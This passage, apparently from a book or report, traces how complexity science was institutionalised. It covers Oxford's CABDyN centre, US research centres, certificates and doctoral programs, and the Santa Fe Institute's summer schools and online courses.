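| October 2009–September 2012 | European Commission | Collective behavior through phones and the internet |

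Going by the grant dates, the first three grants left the cluster without central money in January 2004 and again from August to December of that year. Its members could keep meeting because they all drew their salaries elsewhere, and some had separate research grants. One group already had three years of EPSRC money to study how locusts move in swarms, and others had grants for work on woodland fungi, which forage by growing networks of threads.

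From 2007 the table shows money for research projects and a seminar, but no further grant for the cluster itself. CABDyN also took part in a £3.2 million project, led by the telephone company BT, to make vital networks repair themselves. Projects like these pay people to do a particular piece of work, and those people have to leave when it is finished.

A membership list that Oxford's CABDyN Complexity Centre drew up in about 2014 includes 28 former members, nearly all with jobs elsewhere. Iain Couzin, who studies animal groups, was at Princeton, and the physicist Neil Johnson was in Miami. Others had gone to Imperial College London, Shanghai and Auckland, and one had founded a company. This was good for the field because each of them could take the methods to a new place, but Oxford needed more grants to replace them.

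CABDyN's senior members had permanent posts in their own subjects. The CABDyN Complexity Centre's *CABDyN Management Structure* lists a plant scientist, an evolutionary psychologist, a statistician, an engineer and a computer scientist on the board that oversaw the science. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Complexity, Risk and Resilience*, the researchers came from more than ten departments. CABDyN looked much like NICO in this. Newman of Michigan and Uzzi were both on CABDyN's international board, so the three centers had people in common.

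CABDyN's members met at a journal club and at a seminar, usually on Tuesdays at half past twelve. Felix Reed-Tsochas, a physicist by training and one of its founding directors, kept the group together. He was a lecturer in complex systems at the business school. According to the University of Waterloo, he also belonged to the sociology department and to a networks group at Keble College, and directed a complexity program at the Oxford Martin School, which supports research on large problems across the university. The World Economic Forum's *Felix Reed-Tsochas* also lists him as deputy director of the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society, which paid for the seminar between 2008 and 2011.

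The seminar met mostly at the business school in 2012 and early 2013, then at Keble for two terms, and mostly at the Martin School from spring 2014. A center with no building of its own can borrow rooms if its director has enough friends, but this dependence on him means that very little of the center remains if he becomes busy with something else.

### Where CABDyN's work went

The Oxford Martin School's program ran from 2012 to 2019, with Reed-Tsochas as director. At first it worked alongside CABDyN, and in May 2012 the school advertised a seminar under both names. Much of the program's research took place at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), an economics institute within the Martin School. Reed-Tsochas co-directed INET Oxford's work on complexity economics, which treats the economy as a system of interacting and adapting parts. Several of the research fellows on CABDyN's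 list, such as Omar Guerrero and Hyejin Youn, were by then INET Oxford fellows.

Meanwhile CABDyN's seminar dwindled. The CABDyN Complexity Centre listed 18 talks in the academic year 2012–13, 17 in the next and seven in 2014–15. The last talk listed, on ecological networks, is dated October 20, 2015.

INET Oxford runs its own seminar series on complexity economics. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond hosted it in autumn 2022, according to OxTalks, the university's lecture calendar. Both had spoken at CABDyN, Farmer in 2011, when he was still at SFI. The University of Oxford's *Complexity Economics Seminar Series* lists more talks in autumn 2024, and INET Oxford's *Featured Events* lists another in February 2025. The University of Oxford had more scheduled for that autumn, the last on December 3.

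CABDyN is almost certainly no longer active. Its list of talks stops in 2015, and its page of "current" grants still includes projects that ended in 2012. It probably faded out between 2015 and 2019, when the Martin School's program also ended. The best evidence that it is still active is Saïd Business School's profile *Felix Reed-Tsochas*, which in 2024 still called him a founding co-director of CABDyN, but people keep such titles on their profiles for years, even when a center is inactive.

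By then he was also Professor of Complex Systems at Saïd Business School. The professorship, which belongs to the school, is one of the more lasting results of the Oxford effort.

### When a founder leaves or a grant ends

All three centers have lost people who were there at the start. None of the four men whose initials make up BACH was among Michigan's core faculty by about 2018, though Simon still was. The center survived partly because the generations had overlapped. Page and Newman had joined the last version of the BACH group while Axelrod, Cohen and Holland were still in it, and the center had shares in posts that it could use to keep such people. When a grant ends at Michigan, the center loses a project or a postdoc but keeps its core professors, because the university's regular budget pays their salaries.

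This protection has limits. The college can leave a post empty in a bad year, and the department that shares a post may want a different sort of person next time. The center also has only eight professors, so if two or three left together, it would have to negotiate over several posts at once, probably with different departments.

Northwestern's institute has no posts to refill, so its protection comes from having 36 members across six schools. No single department can do it much harm, and it can always invite interesting people the departments have just hired. The Wednesday seminar has continued even though Diermeier is no longer on the member list and the engineering directorship has changed hands three times.

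NICO's weak point is its sponsors. Having two schools is safer than having one if either loses interest, unless that prompts the other to leave too. NICO also hasn't had to replace Uzzi, who has been a director for at least sixteen years. When he leaves, Kellogg will have to find someone willing to give time to an institute it only half controls, even though Kellogg has a richer one of its own.

At Oxford the grants paid for the research fellows, so when a grant ended, the center lost people as well as projects. Reed-Tsochas, a founder of CABDyN, never left the university, but he took on other programs with more money, and much of the work went with him. If he left Saïd now, the school could appoint another professor of complex systems or let the title lapse.

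These three centers are only weak evidence that shared posts last longer than sponsorship, and sponsorship longer than grants. All three belong to rich universities, in just two countries. Northwestern's arrangement has lasted about as long as Michigan's without any posts of its own, and CABDyN may have faded mainly because the Martin School and INET Oxford offered its people something better. At Oxford, though, grants alone gave nobody a reason to keep the center going once its director had other places to work.

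The funding that replaced or extended the original arrangements has also been tied to particular subjects. The Ryan gift went to a business school. At Michigan, the hiring program favors people whose work the National Institutes of Health might fund. CABDyN's last few seminars included talks on plant tissue and ecology, while the INET Oxford talks of 2024 and 2025 were mostly about economics, energy and climate policy, so they probably suit an economist interested in complex systems better than a plant scientist.

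## Certificates, minors and the few full degree programs

Michigan introduced a graduate certificate in complex systems in autumn 1996, three years before its complexity science center opened. The physicist Robert Savit, who directed the small research program behind the certificate, called it "the first program of its kind at any university" (Pobojewski, 1996, *Graduate Certicate Program in Complex Systems starts this fall*). That may have been true of certificates, but Florida Atlantic University had opened a doctorate in complex systems and brain sciences in 1994, according to *Ph.D Program in Complex Systems and Brain Sciences* (Catan, 2025), a notice that repeats the program's own description.

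Few universities have followed Florida Atlantic in offering a doctorate, because it requires its own admissions, examinations and supervisors, as well as students willing to stake their careers on the degree's name. A university can offer a certificate mostly with what it already has.

### Borrowed teachers and shared courses

Every course at an American university has a code showing which unit offers it, and a cross-listed course has more than one. The University of Vermont, for example, lists Principles of Complex Systems under both complex systems and mathematics. Students from both subjects attend the same lectures. A mathematics student can register under the mathematics code, which usually makes it easier to count the course toward a mathematics degree. The listing also gives the mathematics department a reason to let one of its professors teach the course. Vermont's introductory data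 science course has three codes, for complex systems, statistics and computer science.

Most of the other courses for a certificate can be ones that departments would teach anyway, so the departments only need to leave a few seats free. Binghamton University's *Advanced Graduate Certificate Program in Complex Systems Science and Engineering*, for example, accepts electives from biology, economics, mathematics, physics and political science, among other subjects.

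Binghamton University's *Complex Systems Science and Engineering Graduate Certificate* requires at least 11 credits. Students take a one-credit seminar twice, two electives, and one modeling course, which is either Collective Dynamics of Complex Systems (three credits) or an economics course on agent-based models (four credits). With two three-credit electives, the total is 11 or 12 credits.

The seminar and the course on collective dynamics both carry the course code of one department, systems science and industrial engineering. Hiroki Sayama, the director of Binghamton's complexity center, was a professor in that department when the university formally recognized the center in 2015. Coker (2015) reported in *New center focuses on complex systems* that the center had members from about 15 departments and had led the creation of the certificate. So the certificate draws on many departments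 for its electives but depends mostly on one for its core. Students could replace a withdrawn biology course with another elective, but little of the certificate would remain without the systems science courses.

Professors from several departments can also share a course. At Purdue University, four professors from different fields teach a course together that applies the ideas of complex adaptive systems to global problems such as energy use and natural disasters. Purdue's *Systems Certificate* includes it among the courses that undergraduates can choose. Team teaching gives students a better idea of the field's range than one lecturer could, but if each professor counts it as a full course, the university pays for four courses to offer one. If each counts it as only a quarter of a course, they have little reason to attend one another's lectures.

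The requirements vary a good deal. At the University of Hartford in Connecticut, a complexity center runs a minor, a short program that undergraduates add to their main subject. California State University, Northridge, lists a certificate in its 2025–26 catalog that requires more coursework than the others (CSUN, 2025).

| Program | Credits | Required or core courses | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
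| Binghamton certificate | At least 11 | A seminar taken twice and one modeling course | Graduate students in any subject, and outsiders |
| Vermont certificate | 15 | Two courses on complex systems and one on data science | Graduate students, and outsiders with a bachelor's degree |
| Northridge certificate | 19 | Courses with the program's own code, including mathematical foundations | People who already have a master's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics |
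| Hartford minor | 18 | An introduction to complexity and a course on agent-based modeling | Undergraduates |

A fifteen-credit certificate consists of five courses, perhaps two terms of full-time study. That is enough to learn to build a simulation and analyze a network. The University of Vermont expects applicants to know calculus, statistics and some programming already, so its certificate suits a physicist better than a historian. Binghamton hopes its certificate will also attract students from the humanities.

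### Michigan's graduate certificate

Michigan's certificate is open to students already enrolled in a graduate degree at the university, according to IDP's *Graduate Certificate in Complex Systems*, an education agency's copy of the university's text. Outsiders with a bachelor's degree from any university can also apply, but only if they are US citizens, so foreign students must first be admitted to a graduate degree at Michigan. Complexity Explorer, SFI's education website, describes the outsiders as a select number of students and professionals, so the certificate is mainly for people who already have a department, like the physics student in the earlier example.

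Michigan's center has more control over its courses than Binghamton's does, because it has shares in professors' posts and a course code of its own. University of Michigan's *Complex Systems Courses Offered Fall 2025* lists eight:

- Agent-Based Modeling
- Introduction to Modeling Political Processes
- History and Philosophy of Complex Systems
- Entropy and Information
- Introduction to Adaptive Systems
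- Theory of Complex Systems
- Theory of Social and Technological Networks
- Introduction to Nonlinear Dynamics and the Physics of Complexity

The last six are at the 400 or 500 level. The 400-level courses can count toward the graduate certificate, and undergraduates may take the 500-level ones, so all six can enroll both undergraduates and graduate students. This helps a center with about eight core professors, whose classes might otherwise be very small. Most of the courses have no formal prerequisites, and students can also arrange independent study with a professor.

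The curriculum has changed less than one might expect. Savit's 1996 plan had courses on dynamical systems, adaptive systems, time series and computer modeling, and at least three of those four subjects are easy to recognize in the 2025 list. Networks were not among the topics announced in 1996 but now have their own course, which is unsurprising after the boom in network theory.

Outsiders can't easily find out how many people have earned the certificate in thirty years, which makes the center's main contribution to graduate training hard to measure. *Programs of Study*, the list kept by Michigan's Rackham Graduate School, links most doctoral programs to a dashboard of statistics, but the entry for complex systems has no such link, which is normal for a certificate.

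Michigan lists complex systems only as a certificate, alongside cognitive science and museum studies. It does grant doctorates in other fields that cross disciplines, including bioinformatics, biophysics, applied physics and design science. Bioinformatics is the most useful comparison because, like complex systems, it applies computers to biological data and needed teachers from several departments. Its graduates are in high demand at hospitals and drug companies, and Michigan offers both a master's degree and a doctorate in it.

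The same list includes a certificate in artificial intelligence and data science. A student who wants to show employers he can handle large data sets may well prefer it, even if the complexity courses would teach him some of the same methods.

### Undergraduates at Michigan

Michigan's center offered its first two undergraduate courses in autumn 2008. One, Applied Complex Systems: Emergent Challenges, attracted 28 students, many new to the subject. The office of the provost, the university's chief academic officer, paid for it with a $150,000 grant. For one class that would be more than $5,000 a student, so the money was presumably meant to last several years.

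These figures come from IGERT's *CSCS offers its first two undergraduate courses*, a progress note from the National Science Foundation program that supported some of Michigan's doctoral students. One of those students, Jon Zelner, helped design the course and was its teaching assistant. The Teaching Company, which sells recorded lectures, then made a video based on the course that sold more than 10,000 copies.

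An undergraduate minor started even smaller, with two students enrolled when IGERT's *New undergraduate minor in complex systems* appeared. The minor required foundational courses in theory and modeling, followed by electives from the physical, biological and social sciences.

IGERT provided trainees but did not pay for professorships. The trainees could do work that no department had assigned to anyone. Besides the new course, they helped lead the student workshop described earlier, and IGERT also lists workshops for them that year, including one on the future of agent-based modeling. According to the progress notes, the federal grant persuaded the college to approve the minor and was part of what persuaded the provost to pay for the course. Grant holders have a strong incentive to tell their funder this, but it's plausible that a university would more readily spend its own money on a subject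 that the National Science Foundation had already judged worth supporting.

Even a minor needs some agreement from other departments. The University of Michigan's *Minors Guidelines* require a unit whose proposed minor overlaps heavily with an existing one to consult the department that runs it. If a shared minor isn't feasible, the proposer has to explain why and get the other department's approval. These rules are recent, and the center may have faced different ones. But a field that borrows from physics, statistics and computer science will overlap with another department, usually a larger one.

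The undergraduate program continued after the federal trainees left. It now includes an introductory course in which students apply networks and agent-based models to financial markets, politics, artificial intelligence and the climate, according to a University of Michigan course site. Undergraduate classes have to run every year, so they give a center an argument for hiring that research seldom provides. This is probably why Michigan advertised for a lecturer to teach in the center in 2026–27.

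### Doctoral training centers in Britain

Britain went beyond certificates in the late 2000s, when EPSRC, the government funder that had given Oxford's CABDyN its seed money, paid for doctoral training centers in complexity at Bristol, Warwick and Southampton. Each year a new group of students began a four-year program. They took courses together at first and then did research, often with supervisors from two departments.

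Such a center can do most of what a department does for doctoral students. It chooses them, pays them and decides what they learn in their first year, and students can work on epidemics without convincing a physics department that the subject counts as physics. Unlike a department, which admits students every year unless the university stops it, a training center can admit them only while its grant has places left.

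When EPSRC held its next large competition for training centers in 2013, Warwick won a successor in "mathematics for real-world systems" and Southampton won one in computational modeling. Much of the teaching and many of the supervisors could stay the same. But neither title contained the word "complexity," and students who joined would be less likely to think of themselves as complexity scientists. In 2021, Li Vigni still listed a master's degree at Warwick's Centre for Complexity Science, so the label had not vanished there.

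The British experiment trained groups of doctoral students who knew one another and had learned the same methods, which a certificate rarely does. But it did not create a lasting place to train the next group, because the training depended on a funder whose priorities changed within a decade.

### Doctorates in complexity

Li Vigni named three of the rare doctoral programs dedicated to complexity. The Open University's program in Britain emphasized design and engineering, and Vermont's emphasized data science. Only the program at the University Institute of Lisbon seemed to him to cover SFI's main theories and tools. His list left out Florida Atlantic and a few others, but a complete list would still be short.

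Master's degrees were somewhat more common. Three French and three Italian universities jointly ran one in the physics of complex systems, and the University of Sydney had one with majors in biosecurity, engineering and transport. Master's programs are easier to sustain because most students want jobs outside universities, so the shortage of complexity departments matters little to them.

Vermont opened a complexity center in 2006, added a certificate in 2008 and a master's in 2015, and then created a doctorate, according to the University of Vermont. Each stage made the next one easier to add. Master's students could take courses created for the certificate, and students who had finished the certificate could transfer credits into a graduate degree. Northridge, whose doctorate is in complex systems alone, links the certificate and doctorate even more closely by automatically enrolling every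 doctoral student in the certificate program and awarding both credentials.

The University of Vermont's doctorate belongs to its College of Engineering and Mathematical Sciences, but the university's *Complex Systems and Data Science Ph.D* describes the program's scope as science-wide. Students can work with research groups in different subjects. The group behind the program is now called the Vermont Complex Systems Institute, and in July 2026 it hosted the main international conference on computational social science.

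The University of Vermont's program in complex systems and data science is small. Peterson's *Program in Complex Systems and Data Science*, an undated profile in a guide for students, lists 26 applicants, 19 accepted and six enrolled, apparently across both the master's and the doctorate. It also lists two master's degrees and two other advanced degrees, while College Factual's *University of Vermont Doctorate in Systems Theory*, a weaker source that collects government data, lists one doctorate. The numbers may have grown since, but a cohort of six will not supply many professors to other universities.

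Vermont has also used a federal grant to train students. The US National Institutes of Health gave it $259,245 in 2020, according to NIH's *Training in Complex Systems and Data Science Approaches Applied to the Neurobiology* (2020). Like the money for Michigan's hiring program, the grant is tied to a medical subject. It pays for training data scientists and complexity researchers to study addiction, and addiction researchers to use large data sets and network analysis.

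A center can have its own doctorate, as the one at Florida Atlantic University does. The university's *Center for Complex Systems* describes the center as both a research unit and an academic unit of the college of science. The dean has given it a director and separate associate directors for research and teaching, and some professors hold posts in both the center and psychology. The arrangement is close to Michigan's, with a doctorate added.

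One dissertation suggests why the doctorate matters. In March 2026 a student defended a thesis on alignment failures, in which a learning algorithm optimizes for something other than what its designers intended. One of his two supervisors was a biologist, and his committee included a philosopher and a psychologist. A student in a certificate program would have needed a department to accept the thesis as biology, philosophy or psychology before defending it.

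Even so, that student and another who finished in 2025 both entered through a neuroscience training program run by the university's brain institute. The center's stated aim, as Catan quotes it, is to create "a new breed of neuroscientist", so its graduates can presumably apply for jobs in neuroscience.

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, also trains doctoral students and gives them access to unpublished data from companies and other organizations, according to its *Graduate Program*. Its doctoral training revives part of what SFI's founders wanted in 1984, but without the $250 million endowment they had in mind.

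### Departments, some of them under other names

In the United States, the closest thing to a department of complexity science is often called systems science, an older subject that grew out of engineering and the study of control and feedback, and that overlaps heavily with complexity science. Binghamton's department of systems science and industrial engineering, now a school, can hire professors and grant doctorates in systems science. Sayama has directed a complexity center without needing a half-post from another department, because his own already treats the subject as part of its field.

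In its 2024–25 catalog, Portland State University in Oregon listed a Complex Systems Program beside anthropology and biology, with a master's and a doctorate in systems science, several certificates and a minor. A year later, the university's *Computer Modeling Simulation Graduate Certificate* (2025) listed one of those certificates under a School of Earth, Environment and Society. The program still existed, but it seems to have lost its separate place in the college and become part of a larger unit, despite its full set of degrees.

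Arizona State University has a School of Complex Adaptive Systems in its College of Global Futures, which combines complexity science with work on the environment and society. Central European University in Vienna has a Department of Network and Data Science that offers a doctorate in network science. The University of Tokyo has had a Department of Complexity Science and Engineering since the late 1990s. Some of its professors study plasmas, the hot, electrically charged gases used in fusion research, so the department's name, like that of the Max Planck institute in Dresden, is weak evidence of a connection with SFI.

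China has gone further than any of these universities could on their own, by putting systems science on the government's official list of disciplines in which universities may award degrees. It is a first-level discipline, the same rank as physics or mathematics. Universities with permission can therefore offer doctorates in systems science, and Beijing Normal University has an entire school for the subject. The Chinese label is broader than complexity science and also covers systems engineering and control. Still, it gives a student in Beijing who models epidemics on networks a recognized discipline to belong to, which a student doing the same work in Michigan lacks.

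Even counting these cases, complexity science has very few departments, at least outside China. Most of the exceptions combine it with a subject that has its own job market or funder, such as brain science, data science, engineering or the environment. The programs at Northridge and Lisbon do not, but neither is large or famous.

### Where the graduates go

The University of Vermont expects employers in government, the military, journalism, professional sports and business to seek out its doctoral students as data scientists, but it doesn't promise them careers in complexity science. It says its main goal is to train "the deeply skilled and ethical research data scientists the world needs". That goal is sensible for students who need a job, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the program would train the next generation of complexity researchers.

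Florida Atlantic's graduates have found research posts at Harvard, Brown, Emory, New York University and the Salk Institute, according to Catan. The program chose the names and gave no total, so the list shows that its doctorate can lead to a research career but not how often it does. Two recent graduates had other plans. Florida Atlantic University reported that one, who defended in October 2024, was looking for a career in scientific publishing, and the other, who defended in March 2025, hoped to work in finance.

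Hardly any of these jobs are under the complexity label. If ten programs around the world each produced three doctors of complexity science a year, thirty people would be looking for work annually. Advertisements like Michigan's, for a professor of complex systems, are uncommon enough that most of these graduates would have to apply to physics, psychology or computer science departments, where they would compete with people who have degrees in those subjects. Michigan's core professors came from established subjects, so even the few posts under the label do not necessarily go to people with the matching doctorate.

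A physics student with a certificate is in a safer position because they can apply for any job that requires a doctorate in physics and mention the certificate only when it helps.

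## Summer schools and online courses

Students whose universities offer no certificate in complexity science can get an introduction to it at the Complex Systems Summer School, which SFI has run in Santa Fe since 1988. The 2026 school lasted about three weeks, from June 9 to July 1. The 2025 school lasted four weeks, according to UC Santa Cruz's *2025 SFI Education programs for graduate students*.

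The Santa Fe Institute's *Complex Systems Summer School* invites applications from graduate students, postdocs, professors and professionals in any discipline, including the humanities. Applicants send a CV, a statement of up to two pages, and letters from a supervisor and a collaborator. About 50 people attend, many without much training in mathematics. The school also takes two journalists as fellows, according to *Complex Systems Summer School Journalism Fellowship*, a notice from CASW, an association of science writers. The institute has good reason to want journalists who understand the subject, given the damage Horgan's article did.

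Most of the program takes place at the Institute of American Indian Arts, a college in Santa Fe, with one day a week at SFI. Participants spend the first few days getting to know one another, proposing research projects and forming groups. For the next two weeks they attend lectures, give one another tutorials and work on the projects, which they present in the last three days. Each group then has until early November to submit a report, and those who complete it receive a certificate.

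The lectures cover many subjects. The 24 speakers listed for 2026 included a soft-matter physicist, several ecologists and a scholar of slavery and insurance. Ruyi Tao, writing for the Chinese website Swarma about an earlier four-week school, called the first week "hard mode", with 50 strangers to meet and four lectures each on dynamics and networks. After two weeks, participants were privately asking one another why there were so many topics.

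In 2026 the Santa Fe Institute charged academics $4,500 and people from companies $6,000 to attend its summer school. The fee covered teaching, room and meals, but not travel. If 50 academics paid in full, SFI would collect $225,000, about two percent of the $12 million it spent each year around 2020. Two foundations and two private donors also contributed.

The Santa Fe Institute expects participants in its summer school to seek funding from their own universities or elsewhere, and gives partial scholarships only to those who have tried. In 2024 it also offered to waive the whole fee for some participants. Universities therefore pay much of the cost of the school, as they do for the institute's external professors, and students from poor universities are at a disadvantage.

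### Who works with whom

*A breeding pool of ideas* (Brown, Murray and colleagues, 2021) covers 823 participants and 322 projects from the schools of 2005 to 2019, except 2011, which lacked data. Most participants were students, and about half came from American institutions. Participants chose their own topics and partners, and groups of four were the most common.

The researchers wanted to know whether people chose partners like themselves. They scored each participant by squaring each discipline's share of that person's collaborators and adding the squares. Someone whose four collaborators are all physicists scores 1, while someone who works with a physicist, a biologist, an economist and a programmer scores 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The researchers then randomly reassigned the participants to places in the same network, 500 times for each year, and compared the real average score with the random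 averages. They did the same for gender, career stage, country and university prestige.

On those other four traits, the real groups looked much like random ones. Participants did cluster by discipline in seven of the years, though usually only slightly. The data came from web pages that participants wrote during the school, so some groups may reflect early enthusiasm more than finished work.

The choice of topics was more lopsided. Social and behavioral scientists and physical scientists each made up 17 percent of participants, but 35 percent of the projects were in the social and behavioral sciences and only three percent were in the physical sciences. Most of the physical scientists must have worked outside their own fields. Brown and colleagues suggest that participants found human behavior easier to discuss, or that they were applying methods from physics and mathematics to social questions.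 The archaeologist George Gumerman had complained about something close to the latter at SFI, although a sociologist who pays to attend such a school probably wants to learn those methods.

### A standard set of methods

Li Vigni found in SFI's records that the school was meant to train new complexity scientists in the United States and abroad, and to set an international standard for the field's tools. In physics, university departments do both, but complexity science had almost no departments, so SFI tried to do both in a month each summer.

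Li Vigni also used summer school programs, conferences, interviews and studies of the field's publications to list the methods that recur most often.

| Method | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Dynamical systems, fractals and chaos | Equations for how a system changes over time, including systems where tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails; fractals are shapes with similar detail at every scale |
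| Cellular automata | A grid of cells, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbors |
| Statistical physics | Working out the properties of a whole, such as the pressure of a gas, from the average behavior of its many parts |
| Spin glasses | Models of magnets whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, also useful for other problems with conflicting demands |
| Neural networks | Simple connected units, loosely based on brain cells, that learn as the strengths of their connections change |
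| Genetic networks | Models of genes that switch one another on and off |
| Network theory | The structure of real networks, such as friendships, and how things spread through them |
| Graph theory | The pure mathematics of points joined by lines |
| Agent-based models | Simulated people, animals or firms that each follow their own rules |
| Self-organized criticality | Systems that drive themselves to the point where avalanches of every size occur, as in Bak's sandpile |
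| Genetic algorithms | Programs that solve a problem by mutating and recombining candidate solutions and keeping the best |
| Machine learning | Programs that learn patterns from data |
| Statistics for big data | Methods for finding reliable patterns in very large data sets |

According to Li Vigni, people outside SFI conceived almost all of these methods before SFI existed. The exception is a style of agent-based modeling that the computer scientist Christopher Langton developed there. SFI contributed mostly by combining the methods and applying them to unusual subjects. Someone in Santa Fe who is learning to simulate a magnet may meet an ecologist who wants to use the same model for a forest.

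The standard has changed over time. Unlike Li Vigni's list, the Santa Fe Institute's description of the school includes information theory (the mathematics of messages and uncertainty) and scaling theory (how properties such as an animal's metabolism change with size), but not spin glasses or cellular automata. Both lists include nonlinear dynamics, networks, machine learning and agent-based models. Michigan has separate courses on three of those four, so a Michigan student and a summer school graduate would share a good deal of vocabulary.

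It's hard to say how much of this agreement the summer school produced, because textbooks and conferences spread the same methods. SFI seems to have done better at spreading its tools than at attracting people to the field. In every laboratory he visited, Li Vigni met doctoral students and postdocs who had come for a particular technique, approach or researcher and never mentioned the study of complexity as a reason.

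### Lecture volumes and schools abroad

For its first fifteen or twenty years, SFI published a book series with Addison-Wesley and later Oxford University Press. The summer school's lectures were among the best-selling volumes. Handbooks of complexity science were scarce, so a professor who had never been to Santa Fe could use the lectures as something like a syllabus.

In the early 2000s SFI began to hold schools in Eastern Europe, Asia and South America. One started in Beijing in 2004, in partnership with a physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The National Science Foundation paid for 75 American graduate students to attend the four-week course over three years, according to Grantome's copy of the grant summary, *International Research Experiences for Students (IRES) in Complex Adaptive Systems*. Dave Feldman, a physicist at the College of the Atlantic in Maine, co-directed the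 Beijing school from 2006 to 2008 and has directed the one in Santa Fe since 2017.

Li Vigni writes that the schools abroad led indirectly to new complexity institutes in the host countries, but doesn't name the institutes or explain how this happened. Local professors probably helped to run a school, met one another and some keen students, and then wanted something permanent. The schools can't account for much of the boom in new centers after 2001, because those centers were concentrated in the United States, Britain and France.

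SFI still runs schools with foreign partners. Complexity-GAINs, a two-week program for doctoral students, has four partner institutions in Europe. Complexity Science Hub's *39 PhD students attended the Complexity GAINs International Summer School* describes the program's 2022 session in Vienna. Complexity Explorer, SFI's education website, publishes the teaching materials so that others can set up similar programs, which is a less expensive way to set a standard than sending lecturers to Beijing for a month.

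The Complexity Global School removes the problem of cost. In 2024 SFI held it in Colombia and Santa Fe at the same time, for people from the Americas and western Europe, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Global School* (2024). The 2025 school, in Bogotá, was open to applicants from every country and offered about 60 students free tuition, room and board, and money toward their travel, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Applications open for Complexity Global School 2025* (2025). The Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation paid for it. The school reaches people who could never afford $4,500, but it depends on donors renewing their support.

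Other institutions now copy the format without SFI's help. The Barcelona School of Economics scheduled a five-day course for July 2026, which its *Complexity in Economic and Social Systems* (2026) describes as inspired by SFI's approach.

### Complexity Explorer

In 2010 Melanie Mitchell and Ginger Richardson, then SFI's vice president for education, began planning an online course. Mitchell later told Complexity Explorer (2023) that many people had wanted to come to the summer school but could not afford it or get a place. The John Templeton Foundation gave money in 2011, and Mitchell first taught Introduction to Complexity in early 2013. All of Complexity Explorer's courses are now free.

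| Introduction to Complexity | Enrolled | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| First run, early 2013 | Nearly 7,100 | About 1,200 (17%) |
| Autumn 2014 | 4,275 | 427 (10%) |
| First five runs together | About 27,000 | 13.1% on average |
| Total by September 2023 | 45,116 | Not published |
| Total by March 2026 | 60,000 | Not published |

The Santa Fe Institute's online complexity course has gained about 6,000 learners a year since 2023, so interest has not faded. The figures for the first run come from the institute's *Q&A with Melanie Mitchell on SFI’s massive open online course in complexity* (2013), and the latest total comes from Complexity Explorer's *Reflecting on Intro to Complexity* (2026).

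Most of the 60,000 people who have enrolled in Complexity Explorer's online courses probably don't finish. Complexity Explorer calls the completion rate "a bit misleading", since many people enroll only to look around, and prefers to count those who take the tests at the end of each unit. Even if only 13 percent finished, that would be nearly 8,000 people, about as many as the summer school would teach in 160 years at its present size.

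The total number of people using the website is less certain. Complexity Explorer (2023) reported 80,981 registered users, but in 2024 the Santa Fe Institute still listed 64,000 on its own site, a figure that may have been out of date. By 2026 it had raised this to more than 90,000.

Online courses serve SFI's aim of standardizing the tools very well, because thousands of people learn the same methods in the same order from the same teacher. They are less suited to recruiting researchers, because a student who watches the lectures alone learns what an agent-based model is but does not spend three weeks building one with an ecologist and an economist.

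### Young researchers at the annual conference

The young researchers' branch of the Complex Systems Society runs a short "Warm-Up" event for people starting their careers. CCS 2026's *Program* schedules it for October 9 and 10, 2026, just before the society's annual conference. During the conference, the young researchers also have an evening panel on using artificial intelligence in their work, and an editor from the Public Library of Science is scheduled to advise early-career researchers on getting published.

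The Warm-Up lasts two days, which is too short to learn a method properly. But participants who meet twenty people there will know someone for the rest of the week, and some of them may later review each other's papers. The event is also easier to fit in than a summer school, at least for students already going to the conference.

### A student goes to Santa Fe and comes home

Suppose the physics student from the earlier example, who works on epidemics, applies to the summer school. In the winter he asks his supervisor and a collaborator for letters, and in late March he hears from SFI. He then has about ten weeks to find $4,500 and the airfare. His supervisor might pay from a grant, if its rules allow it.

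Some applicants from abroad need a visa, and the wait for an appointment can exceed a year, so SFI tells them to contact their consulate as soon as they decide to apply. It also suggests that they describe the program as a "seminar series" or "scientific conference", because the word "school" could lead officials to think they need a student visa, which SFI does not sponsor.

At a summer school in Santa Fe, a student might join an anthropologist and two computer scientists to model how rumors spread. The student would already know the mathematics from work on epidemics. The anthropologist might explain that people often repeat a rumor they don't believe, which the student's equations had left out. The group would present a rough model on the last weekend and agree to keep working by video call.

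A student returns from the summer school able to build agent-based models, which perhaps none of the professors in his department teach, and knowing whom to ask about them. He can pass some of this on. In *Back to school*, Tjuka (2022) presented the summer school to her home department, from the application to the lectures. At a few thousand dollars, this is a good bargain for a department, which doesn't have to hire anyone or change its curriculum.

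A physics student who attends the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) summer school can't earn a degree there, because SFI is not accredited and does not grant degrees, according to ShareNM, a directory of New Mexico nonprofits. The school doesn't give him a job or a supervisor either. SFI researchers advise the groups during the school, but in July he returns to a supervisor who expects a physics thesis. He then has to divide his time between that thesis and his group's project on rumors, and his partners have their own theses to write. If his supervisor thinks that rumors are not physics, the project will probably stop with the November report.

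Returning from a summer school is easier for a student who already belongs to a complexity program. Aviral Chawla, a doctoral student at the University of Vermont, attended the Santa Fe summer school in 2024 with more than 40 others, according to St. John's College's *How a Classic Liberal Arts Education Set Aviral Chawla Up for Success*. He returned to a university where complexity science is a recognized doctoral subject. The program for the 2026 conference lists him as the second-prize winner for a student presentation, on how American universities make policies about generative AI. His two co-authors work at Vermont, so his supervisors and colleagues there probably contributed more to the prize than the month in Santa Fe did.

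### What the alumni did next

Nobody seems to have published an independent study of the alumni's careers, so the evidence consists of individual stories and the Santa Fe Institute's (SFI) own counts. In 2012 the institute's *Complex Systems Summer School 2012-CSSS Success Stories* reported that most graduates were still in academia, that many had tenure, and that nearly two dozen had become postdocs at SFI. If about 50 people had attended each year since 1988, roughly one in fifty had become an SFI postdoc.

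The other claims are hard to interpret. Most participants are graduate students or postdocs when they apply, and a selection committee picks them from a large pool, so many of them would probably get tenure whether or not they went to Santa Fe.

Some alumni have made careers in the field. Paul Hooper went from the summer school to a fellowship at SFI and then became its director of education. In 2018 he organized the institute's first alumni gathering, thirty years after the school began. But SFI would more easily hear about a graduate like him than about one who went back to chemistry and never used network analysis again.

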